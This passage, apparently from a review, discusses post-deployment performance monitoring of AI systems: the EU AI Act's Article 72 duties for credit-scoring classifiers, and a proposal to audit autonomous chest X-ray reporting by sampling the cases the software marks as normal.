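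The evidence for methods of monitoring generative AI is weaker than the evidence for monitoring classifiers. Most of the review's sources on generative AI monitoring are industry pages whose claims nobody has formally evaluated. For instance, one supplier reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs, which shows wide use but not how many faults its tool missed.

### What the rules require

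The EU's AI Act treats the credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, and Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after launch. Here the provider is the lender, because it built the classifier and put it into service. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026, the provider must set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. It must collect and analyse data on the classifier's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check that the classifier still meets the Act's requirements.

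Article 72 doesn't specify either family of methods, or any statistical test, measure of error, sample size or false alarm rate. But it requires data on performance, so a lender that only compared applications would probably struggle to comply. An error check fits the wording more closely, and a data check can support the error check while outcomes are missing.

The Act's original *Chapter IX* required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this requirement with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Financial institutions may build the monitoring into systems they already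 run under financial services law if this gives equivalent protection.

In British hospitals, the law still requires a person to sign each X-ray report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses what would have to change before software could report normal X-rays on its own. Radiologists would no longer see these images, so hospitals would lose their usual way of finding mistakes. Waiting for reports of harm wouldn't be enough, because staff report few incidents with medical devices.

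Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal. This is performance-based monitoring with labels on demand, and it takes a lot of work when mistakes are rare. If the share of these X-rays with missed abnormalities rose from 1% to 2%, radiologists would have to read about 790 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. This assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level and a baseline rate that is known exactly. At 20 X-rays a day, the reading would take 40 days.
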